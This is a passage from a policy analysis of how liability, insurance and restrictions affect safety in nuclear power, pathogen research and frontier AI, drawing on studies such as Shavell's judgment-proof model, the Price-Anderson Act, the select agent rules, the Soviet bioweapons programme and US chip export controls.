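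An effect that depends so much on two years could easily be a coincidence. The median sale took place in 2001, so the data from before 2008 already cover several years under new owners at many reactors. A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that the sales had no effect, because a modest improvement is hard to detect when shutdowns are infrequent. Lei and Tsai also studied only shutdowns, so their paper doesn't overturn the findings on fires and radiation exposure. Together, the two studies provide weak evidence that the new owners made reactors safer and little evidence that they made them less safe.

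### Slower licences and fewer incidents

*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) comes closer to testing safety regulation itself. In the 1970s, American regulators began taking much longer to license reactors. A 1971 court ruling required them to prepare their own environmental studies, and campaigners and state governments were challenging plants more often. Benson examined whether reactors that waited longer for an operating licence later had fewer incidents. The data consist of 45,235 monthly observations of 115 reactors from 1984, when standard reporting rules took effect, to 2020.

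A 1% longer review was associated with about 0.4% fewer reported incidents. The average review lasted 20.9 months for licences issued before the court ruling and 81.6 months for applications made after it. An increase of that size corresponds to 42% fewer incidents. With different sets of controls, Benson's results imply a reduction of between 31% and 50%.

Benson compared reactors in the same year and allowed for differences including their age, size, ownership and builders' experience, but doesn't claim that longer reviews caused the improvement. Review time is also a rough measure of scrutiny. Some utilities delayed the process because they were short of money or expected less demand for electricity, and work on the two Watts Bar reactors in Tennessee stopped for years after their owner had applied. The reported incidents are rarely serious, so a 42% fall in reports may correspond to a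 much smaller fall in the risk of a meltdown, or to none.

The long-term trend is a reason to be cautious about inferring meltdown risk from the number of reports. The typical reactor filed 97.2% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984, but few people would conclude that a meltdown had become 97.2% less likely. Hunter's figures for backup generators, which keep a reactor's cooling system running when outside power fails, show no such improvement. Generator failures caused 16 precursors between 2022 and 2024, tying the record set between 1990 and 1992.

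Benson found no link between later incidents and the time regulators spent on the earlier construction permit. Those reviews may have achieved nothing, or the method may have been unable to detect their effect. Many safety problems raised in permit hearings applied to all reactors. In the early 1970s, for example, regulators wrote new standards for the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core during an accident, and applied them even to reactors that already had licences. If those standards prevented meltdowns at all reactors, a comparison between reactors would not show the benefit. Rules that apply to everyone may therefore be the hardest to evaluate, even if they are the best at preventing disasters.

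### Evidence that doesn't require a disaster

Inspectors can check whether operators have changed their behaviour long before there are enough accidents to measure an effect, and engineers can test whether the required safeguards work. *Book Review*, a LessWrong essay on the history of nuclear power, recounts that the first American nuclear regulator had no accidents to learn from. The regulator tried to imagine the worst accident that could realistically happen and asked designers to prove that their reactors would withstand it. Such a proof does not cover accidents that nobody imagined.

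The rule of three is much more useful for parts than for whole reactors. If a type of backup generator starts successfully 300 times in a row, its failure rate is probably below 1%. If a plant has two of them and they fail independently, the chance of both failing when needed is below 1 in 10,000. Checking that figure directly would take 30,000 attempts in a row in which at least one of the pair started. But this calculation assumes independence, and a flood can disable both generators at once. Reactors can also share equipment. In 2024 one faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania increased the risk at two reactors for 96 days.

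Comparing jurisdictions can help when some adopt a rule and others don't, as happened with seat belt laws. Such comparisons are harder to interpret for nuclear power, because countries also differ in their reactors, electricity markets and exposure to earthquakes. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) found that the effect of opening electricity markets on reactor reliability varied widely by country, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. The study measured reliability, not safety, but it suggests that American results may not apply elsewhere.

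Combining data from different countries shortens the wait for evidence about severe accidents. The world's 388 reactors would accumulate 30,000 reactor-years in about 77 years, compared with 300 years for a country with 100 reactors. But a global total can't show which country's rules work best, and if researchers divide the reactors into groups to compare rules, each group takes longer to provide enough evidence. Comparing minor incidents is quicker, though a country with strict reporting rules may look more dangerous than one where operators leave incidents unreported.

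## Whether making companies pay for accidents makes them safer

If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, regulators would have less need to measure small changes in the risk of disaster. Each company would have a reason to estimate and reduce its own risks, which it usually understands better than an official does. This incentive is weaker when an accident could cost more than the company owns, because the company can't pay for the harm beyond that amount. This is known as the judgment-proof problem.

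### Harm that a company can't pay for

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how having too few assets to pay for the harm from an accident weakens a company's incentive to take precautions. Let x be the amount a company spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm. The total expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. A company whose assets, y, are smaller than h can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y and spends too little on precautions.

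Suppose a $200 million precaution would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It would save society $500 million in expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so the precaution would save it only 0.5% of that, or $50 million, and the company would not buy it.

This calculation assumes strict liability, which makes a company pay for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would accept the precaution as reasonable care, buying it removes the company's whole liability, which saves the company 1% of its assets instead of the 0.5% it would save under strict liability.

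| Company's assets | Value of the precaution to the company under strict liability | Value under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
| $40 billion | $200 million | $400 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |

The $10 billion company wouldn't take the precaution under either rule, though the minimum size at which a company would take it is half as large under negligence. Negligence also relies on courts to recognise which precautions were worth taking. Trout notes that in practice courts mostly compare a company with the best practice in its industry, which doesn't help if the whole industry skips the precaution.

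A regulator could require the precaution. The company would then still run a 0.5% risk of a $100 billion accident, an expected cost of $500 million, but would expect to pay only $50 million of that. If the project earned $300 million after paying for the precaution, the company would go ahead even though the expected harm exceeded the profit. Safety rules can therefore make each reactor or AI system less dangerous while companies still build too many of them.

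Shavell argues for combining liability with regulation because a regulator can't see every company's circumstances and has to set one standard for all. That standard is too lax for the companies with the most dangerous operations. Liability gives them a reason to exceed it, so the regulator can set it somewhat lower and spare the safer companies needless expense. But in his model, if companies' assets are small enough compared with the harm, liability doesn't lead any of them to exceed the standard, and adding it to regulation achieves nothing. A $10 billion company that could cause a $100 billion accident may well be in that position, so the theory implies that preventing the largest catastrophes depends mostly on regulation.

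Evidence from much smaller accidents suggests that companies respond to what they can lose. When Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds against their environmental liabilities, which made those liabilities harder to escape through bankruptcy, about 6% of producers left the market immediately. In a 2019 study cited by Trout, the economist Judson Boomhower found that they were mostly small companies with worse environmental records than average, and that environmental outcomes then improved sharply. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can also exclude people whose work is worth its risks but who can't afford to qualify. A requirement of $100 billion in assets, for example, would exclude almost everyone.

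### Who pays for a nuclear accident

In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them. In response, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which limited their liability and guaranteed some money for victims. According to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), the original limit was $560 million. Private insurers provided $60 million of this and the federal government provided the rest. Reactor owners have since taken over the government's share for large reactors.

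The current amounts are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*. The totals below are based on 95 reactors, the July 2025 count in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site | $500 million |
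| Payments after the accident | All reactor owners, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% on those payments | All reactor owners | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

Owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims of a very large accident might wait more than six years for the full amount. If the damage exceeded the limit, Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from Fukushima at more than $200 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), three reactors at one American site could count as three accidents, which would raise the limit to $47.8 billion.

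Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy, because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of money, and that owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The case for the subsidy is weaker for small reactors. Reactors below 100 megawatts don't contribute to the shared payments, and total liability for an accident at one is only $560 million. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would produce 462 megawatts, yet a single insurance policy of at most $74 million would cover it. The government would pay for damage above that amount, up to the $560 million limit.

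Even below the limit, a careless owner pays only a small share of the damage. After a $10 billion accident, private insurance would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners would split the other $9.5 billion. Each owner, including the one that caused the accident, would owe $100 million, or 1% of the damage, for each of its reactors.

In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) calculated how these payments affect safety decisions. At the time, the maximum was $5 million per reactor, and Congress was considering much larger sums. The NRC had recently ordered plants to install new safety systems, including computer displays to help operators understand an emergency, but had set no common deadline. Owners could save money by waiting for the equipment to get cheaper as other plants adopted it. In the model, the first buyers pay $17 million, half of that cost falls by 10%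 a year, and the equipment reduces the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%.

| Maximum payment per reactor | Owner's wait if everyone pays equally | Wait if installing the equipment earns a 30% discount |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.81 years | 3.64 years |
| $65 million | 3.58 years | 1.65 years |
| $105 million | 3.43 years | 0.54 years |

When payments are equal, raising the maximum from $5 million to $105 million speeds up installation by less than five months. Even at $105 million, the safer equipment saves an owner only about $3,000 a year in expected payments, because it lowers them only if it prevents an accident at that owner's plant. The discount is worth much more, since it reduces the owner's bill no matter which plant has the accident. Dubin and Rothwell concluded that payments tied to each reactor's risk would improve safety more than equal ones.

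These results come from a model that assumes owners can't pass the payments on to their customers. Discounts would also require someone to judge which reactors were safer, and riskier owners would have to pay more to keep the total the same. Congress raised the maximum to $63 million in 1988 but kept the payments equal. In the model, the increase would have sped up installation by less than three months, while adding the 30% discount would have saved more than two years.

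Private insurers did charge according to risk, but the differences were small. A plant's safety record could lower its premium by 20% or raise it by 30%. The average annual premium in 1987 was about $800,000, so the premiums of the best and worst plants differed by roughly $400,000 a year. By Dubin and Rothwell's figures, the owner of a closed plant would spend that much on replacement electricity in about seven hours.

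### After Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Arceneaux and colleagues report no detectable health effects. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, but the cleanup cost $973 million. The owner also had to buy replacement electricity and didn't restart the undamaged reactor next door until October 1985.

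A reactor's owner therefore has strong financial reasons to prevent a meltdown even if it owes its neighbours nothing. It has much weaker reasons to pay for a stronger containment building, which mainly protects other people after the owner has lost the reactor. Liability could add most to the owner's reasons to invest in containment, but the Price-Anderson limit on what owners must pay weakens that effect for the worst accidents.

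President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, criticised both the nuclear industry and its regulator, the NRC. It said the agency had concentrated on equipment and paid too little attention to the people running it. In 1977 a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators had cut back the emergency water, much as happened later at Three Mile Island. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors wanted it to give other plants clearer instructions, but these hadn't reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident. The commission also warned that following a mass of regulations could distract people from safety, and told the industry to set and enforce its own standards.

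Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Its inspectors, including engineers borrowed from other utilities, spend about two weeks at a plant roughly every two years and watch how people work. INPO eventually began rating plants from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it has revealed them at private meetings of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who could suffer from an accident there.

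Insurance adds to this pressure. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up their own sites, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, sells this cover. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. In principle, a utility that INPO expelled could lose the insurance it needs to keep operating.

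The political scientist Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that this system had made the industry much safer. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. The title refers to the utilities' fear that another serious accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. The Price-Anderson payments give owners a financial reason to worry about each other's plants too, but because the payments are equal, they do little to reward an owner for its own safety.

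INPO had less success when it acted alone. For years it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the utility's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees considered the threat of government action essential to the system, so even the strongest case for self-regulation depends on a regulator that can close a plant.

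Several other things could explain the fall in shutdowns. The NRC stationed inspectors at plants, tightened the rules on training, and required the new safety systems that Dubin and Rothwell studied. Utilities also had a strong financial reason to avoid shutdowns, because replacing a large reactor's output could cost more than $1 million a day. And operators were gaining experience with reactors that had been new in the 1970s. The statistical studies of reactor safety can't separate INPO's effect from these, because every American nuclear utility joined INPO while the other changes were happening.

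The cost of a shutdown can also make an owner less careful. In 2001 the NRC's staff wanted Davis-Besse to close by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to limit the owner's financial losses. Critics took this as evidence of regulatory capture, but pressure from INPO and the insurers, who also oversaw the plant, hadn't prevented the damage either.

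### Insurance for frontier AI

Trout wants to use a similar arrangement for frontier AI, and compares two ways of making insurance compulsory.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers, and companies that use their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many harms, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
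| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can leave out catastrophes | Insurers must cover dangers such as failures of critical infrastructure |
| Insuring through a company's own subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve little. Insurers would compete for new customers by offering limited policies, then wait for claims data to work out how to set prices. They would spread their attention across many small policies, and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries that had no reason to challenge them. Under the narrow mandate, an insurer could lose billions of dollars in one accident, so it would have to study the danger beforehand. With only a few customers, it could also inspect each one closely.

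Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell such policies. Industry insiders told Trout that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10% of the maximum payout each year, and Trout expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, as the utilities did. If they refused, it would require insurance companies to provide the cover jointly. Either insurer would probably have a monopoly, which Trout considers an advantage because the insurer could pay for safety research without then losing its customers to a competitor. Trout prefers to combine this with strict liability because, under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer might oppose better safety standards, which would make its customers easier to sue.

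A $2 billion policy would do little to solve the judgment-proof problem, however. In the earlier example, the company was worth $10 billion and the accident would cost $100 billion. If the insurer could see whether the company had taken the $200 million precaution and adjusted the premium exactly, the precaution would lower the premium by 0.5% of $2 billion, or $10 million. The company's total benefit would rise from $50 million to $60 million, so it would still decline the precaution. The policy would have to cover $30 billion before the precaution paid for itself. This example shows that a higher limit could make companies much more careful, although Trout suggests that it wouldn't beyond some level of damages.

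The better argument for mandatory insurance is that an insurer might make companies safer in ways that its prices alone would not. It could refuse to cover a company that lacked basic protections, pay for research that benefits the whole industry, or correct founders who underestimate their own risks. These benefits depend more on the insurer's skill and independence than on the size of the policy.

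#### Moral hazard

Insurance creates more moral hazard when the insurer can't observe how careful the policyholder is. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $100,000 in assets might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 to that person. With $500,000 of cover and an insurer that can observe the improvement, the same cut lowers the premium by $500. If the insurer can't observe it, the premium stays the same, and the person has less reason to be careful than without insurance.

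Shavell also imagines a utility with $200 million in assets that has to buy a $1 billion policy. An insurer can check that the plant has a particular safety device, but may not know how well the utility trains its operators. The utility might then spend less on training than it would have with its own $200 million at risk. An insurer of AI developers would face the same difficulty, because it could check how a developer protects a model's files more easily than whether researchers had properly investigated a worrying test result.

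Studies of underground fuel tanks suggest that insurers can overcome moral hazard if they know what to look for. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that the frequency of leaks fell by more than 20% after a state closed its public cleanup fund and tank owners turned to private insurers, who charged according to risk. This supports Dubin and Rothwell's argument for risk-based payments. Trout counts such leaks among the catastrophic pollution risks that insurance has reduced, but most cost far less than Trout's $100 million threshold for a catastrophe, and insurers had many past leaks to learn from.

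Under Trout's mandate, moral hazard would be worst for accidents costing up to $2 billion, because the policy would pay for them in full. Moral hazard would matter less in a $100 billion catastrophe, which would bankrupt the $10 billion company with or without insurance. Insurers could still make small accidents expensive for developers by requiring developers to pay the first part of any claim.

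#### Setting a price without past losses

Insurers have no past AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from. Trout argues that they can usually manage if they have at least thought of the danger. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while many insurers that covered business closures had not planned for one and lost heavily. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers' losses that year came to only 32.4% of their premiums. But their policies excluded many of the worst possible attacks, so this success is weaker evidence of how they would price a catastrophe that they had to cover.

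Nuclear insurers also had few accidents to learn from. Dubin and Rothwell calculated that the average premium in the 1980s implied a risk of a serious accident at least thirty times the NRC's estimate, even if administration took 60% of the money. The insurers returned some of the premiums when claims stayed low. In 1983, for example, they refunded 37% of what they had collected in 1973. An insurer can stay in business this way without knowing the true risk, but a plant's owner can't use its prices to work out how much a new precaution is worth.

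Insurers could use prices to make developers safer only if they knew which developers were more dangerous. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could know this, because cyber insurers have struggled to judge individual companies. Trout accepts that this is a serious problem but replies that insurers can require particular protections and charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. Charging by scale wouldn't reward a developer for being careful, but it might discourage reckless expansion, which safety rules often fail to do.

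A mutual insurer could draw on the developers' own engineers, who understand the systems best. If four developers shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay $500 million, so all of them would have a strong reason to inspect one another. But AI developers compete for the same customers, and they would have to reveal their most valuable secrets to their rivals. In the 1980s, by contrast, most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so they could let a neighbour's engineers into a plant without losing customers.

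## Whether restricted work stops, moves or goes into hiding

A restriction tries to stop dangerous work, or certain ways of doing it, whereas liability and insurance allow the work to continue and charge someone for the harm. People who wanted to do the restricted work may give up, as the government hoped, move it outside the rule's scope (displacement), or continue in secret.

A government that restricts work may not be able to tell whether it has stopped, moved or gone into hiding, because the work disappears from its records in all three cases. Hidden work is the hardest to count because nobody hears about the successful cases. Most known examples involve people who were careless, unlucky or betrayed by a colleague.

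### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried that bacteria carrying the combined DNA might spread disease. In April 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg decided to ask researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Time's *DOOMSDAY* notes that scientists had not tried to police themselves like this since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. Many biologists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the pause was "universally observed".

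That claim can only cover laboratories whose work other scientists could see. The pause was also fairly easy to keep, because it applied to a few kinds of experiment in a young field and researchers expected it to end soon. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, and most agreed that the work should resume under strict guidelines.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued those guidelines in 1976. They required stronger precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and applied to institutions that received NIH money. Companies had no legal duty to follow them, though many said they would. Congress considered several bills to cover industry and passed none.

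The guidelines soon hindered a race to produce human insulin in bacteria, which Stephen Hall describes in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987). In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco used biological material that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and started again, and the public found out months later from a report in *Science*. A Harvard team needed a maximum-security laboratory to work with the human gene and couldn't get one in the United States, so it flew to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. The company Genentech built the gene chemically, which avoided the strict rules on human DNA, and won the race.

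Two of these three responses displaced the work, and neither seems to have made anything more dangerous. Porton Down was one of the most secure laboratories in the world. The rules on human DNA existed partly because a sample might carry something harmful that nobody knew about, and building a gene from scratch avoided that risk.

In 1980, Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without waiting for the university's approval. NIH cut his funding after the story came out. It could punish him for work done abroad because he still depended on its money at home.

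NIH began relaxing its recombinant DNA guidelines in 1978 and dropped most of the restrictions in the early 1980s. Tests had found less danger than scientists feared, and nobody had fallen ill from the work. Other industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, so researchers had little to gain by moving. The episode probably set the field back by two or three years at most.

Local rules did not drive the industry away either. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies, after a public dispute that had halted some experiments for months. Biotechnology companies moved in anyway, probably mainly because of Harvard and MIT. The recombinant DNA case is good evidence about whether scientists comply with a restriction, but because the hazard turned out to be small, it is almost no evidence about whether compliance prevents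 disasters.

### American rules on dangerous pathogens

In 1995 a man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by post from an American supplier. No law stopped him from owning them, so prosecutors convicted him of wire fraud for faking the paperwork. *Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015) recounts how the case led to the "select agent" rules, which restrict access to listed pathogens and toxins that could cause severe harm. Morse worked for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and helped lead the committee that designed the original rules.

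At first, laboratories had to register only if they sent or received a listed agent. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax, which killed five people. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held the bacteria, but the list was probably incomplete because some laboratories had never sent or received any. New laws in 2001 and 2002 made laboratories register any listed agents they possessed and required security checks on everyone with access to them.

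More than one prominent researcher responded to regulation by publicly giving up work on select agents, and some curators reportedly destroyed their collections instead of registering them. Morse cautions that nobody knows how many collections disappeared, or how many would have closed for lack of money anyway.

Dias and colleagues studied the field as a whole in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, using published research on anthrax and Ebola. They counted papers, authors and collaborations before and after the laws, and compared the number of papers with the research money awarded. As a control, they also looked at *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules don't cover.

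| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on anthrax, Ebola and *Klebsiella* all became more expensive. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers would otherwise have risen as much as that of *Klebsiella* papers, the extra increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. The rules may not explain all of that. Morse points out that the study didn't allow for changes in the kind of research or for the rising cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Biodefence funding also rose sharply after 2001, and a field that suddenly has much more money may spend it less efficiently.

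The work didn't stop. Researchers published more papers on Ebola and anthrax than before, more institutions took part, and new scientists joined, though many soon left. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew on Ebola but shrank on anthrax. The decline occurred only in the anthrax research that the rules restricted least, which didn't use live, virulent bacteria. The study covered American research, so it couldn't show whether foreign laboratories took over projects that Americans had dropped.

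Risk can rise even when each dollar produces fewer papers. Suppose, with invented figures, that funding for anthrax research rose tenfold while the number of papers per dollar fell from 17 to 3. Researchers would still publish about 76% more papers, and would probably handle the bacteria more often. The danger of each experiment would depend on what the extra money bought. Better containment and training would make experiments safer, while hours spent on inventory forms might do very little. Both count as lost efficiency in Dias and colleagues' measure.

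More research also means more people with access. By the end of 2012 the government had approved over 13,000 people at more than 400 facilities. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. However, the suspect died before a trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the question. If the FBI was right, a background check might not have stopped the attack, and a larger workforce gives a future attacker more chances to gain access. In 2012 the government added rules for the most dangerous agents, including ongoing checks on the people who work with them.

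Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents and none of theft. By the rule of three, seven years without a theft shows only that thefts happen less often than about once every two years, assuming laboratories notice and report them. There are no comparable figures from before the rules. The reporting system also missed some failures. In 2015 the Army discovered that its Dugway laboratory in Utah had for years been sending other laboratories live anthrax that it believed was dead.

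The rules also can't control access to select agents outside laboratories. Many occur naturally in the United States, and a person with some training could collect them without stealing anything. The rules offer more protection against the misuse of smallpox, which survives only in laboratories.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters say it helps scientists anticipate epidemics and design vaccines, while critics say an accident could start a pandemic. The United States has restricted this research mostly by withholding federal money.

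| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Funding pause | No new federal money for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS; other funders asked to pause voluntarily |
| December 2017 | Review framework | Ended the pause and added a special review for the riskiest proposals |
| May 2024 | Wider oversight policy | Required researchers and institutions to screen more kinds of work from May 2025 |
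| May 2025 | Executive order | Suspended funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function work at home, ended it in countries such as China, and ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy |
| July 2026 | New policy | Bans federal funding for seven categories of research |

The 2014 pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later let 10 of them continue. The other 11 are the clearest evidence that federally funded work stopped, at least for a time. No one seems to have systematically studied what those teams did next, so some may have found other money or redesigned their experiments.

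There is little evidence of relabelling, and the best-known case is disputed. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, whether the pause applied to its experiments. EcoHealth argued that it didn't, and NIH agreed on condition that the group report certain unexpected results. NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report one such result promptly, which the group denied. The case shows how much can depend on a funder accepting a researcher's description of an experiment. It isn't an example of American work moving abroad to avoid the pause, because the collaboration with Wuhan began before the pause did.

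The 2017 framework had a similar weakness. In its first five years, only three projects went through its special review. Scientists may have stopped proposing risky experiments, or officials may have classed very few proposals as risky enough to need the review.

The 2026 policy is meant to close some of these gaps. It covers all pathogens and sends proposals that may be dangerous to a new government board, so the agency funding the work no longer judges it alone. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that violators can lose their grants and be barred from new federal life-science funding for up to five years. Scientists must assess their own work before they apply, and a heavy penalty gives them a reason not to mislabel a dangerous project. Because the definitions are vague, it may also deter them from harmless projects.

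Some of the work that has stopped may never have posed much pandemic risk. According to Huxiu, the 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still suspended, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, fears that the new policy could be too lax or too strict.

As of December 2026, the restrictions still leave a large gap because they don't cover privately funded research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy, which was due to take effect in mid-November, applies only to federally supported research. A government working group will consider what to do about private funding. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the country should pay for safer laboratories instead of prohibiting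 research that helps to detect and treat disease.

Cutting off foreign partners could also reduce American influence over them. A foreign laboratory with an NIH grant has to accept NIH's conditions, but if it finds the money elsewhere, it can continue the same experiment without them. There is little public evidence that this has happened on any scale, but a dataset of American grants wouldn't show it.

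### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union is the worst known example of concealment. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that looked after the treaty, which came into force in 1975. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

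At about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government decided to expand its weapons programme and use the new methods of genetic engineering. It set up Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Some Soviet biologists were secretly trying to make weapons with recombinant DNA while Western biologists were debating its safety. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak.

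In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but several respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Matthew Meselson and colleagues then showed in a 1994 paper in *Science* that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

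The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for well over a decade under the Biological Weapons Convention before a defector and a change of government exposed it. Inspectors might have found it sooner, but their job would have been difficult because a vaccine factory can make weapons with much of the same equipment. Unlike a CFC plant, it also releases nothing during normal operation that a distant monitoring station could detect. When British and American officials visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, they saw much that looked suspicious, but their hosts denied everything. In Iraq, UN inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War, yet the government did not admit it had an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995, four years after inspections began.

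The United States cited this difficulty in 2001 when it rejected a draft verification system for the convention, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. But even weak inspections might make a programme of 60,000 people harder to hide, though a small one could still escape notice.

#### Did the treaty make it worse?

The timing of the Soviet programme's growth suggests that the treaty may have contributed to it, but timing alone does not prove this. A secret stockpile becomes more valuable when other countries give up the weapon. The ban also gave Soviet leaders a reason to hide the work inside civilian institutes, where outsiders would find it harder to identify.

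There are better explanations than the ban for the growth itself. The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how leading Soviet scientists persuaded the government that genetic engineering offered a military opportunity. Many officials also didn't believe that the United States had ended its programme in 1969, and American intelligence had fed the Soviets false information that may have encouraged their suspicion. The Soviet Union was expanding its chemical arsenal in the same period, when no treaty banned possessing chemical weapons, so a ban isn't needed to explain why it wanted more biological ones.

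The treaty probably affected where the programme was hidden more than whether it existed. It may still have made disaster more likely if Western governments trusted it enough to neglect their intelligence and defences. Its benefits are just as hard to measure, because nobody knows how many other countries would have built these weapons without it.

### Chips for Chinese AI companies

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these controls as part of an effort to stop Chinese companies from obtaining the computing power for frontier AI, because of its importance to the military and economic struggle between the two countries. Safety is at most part of their purpose, and they don't require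 anyone to make AI safer. But they show how developers respond when a government restricts something they badly want.

For several years the controls covered the sale of chips but largely left companies free to rent them. A Chinese developer could use Nvidia's best chips over the internet as long as the chips were in another country. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that in August 2026 an American agency was mapping how Chinese companies did this legally. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reports that in early November the Beijing company Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was still looking for more chips to rent in European data centres.

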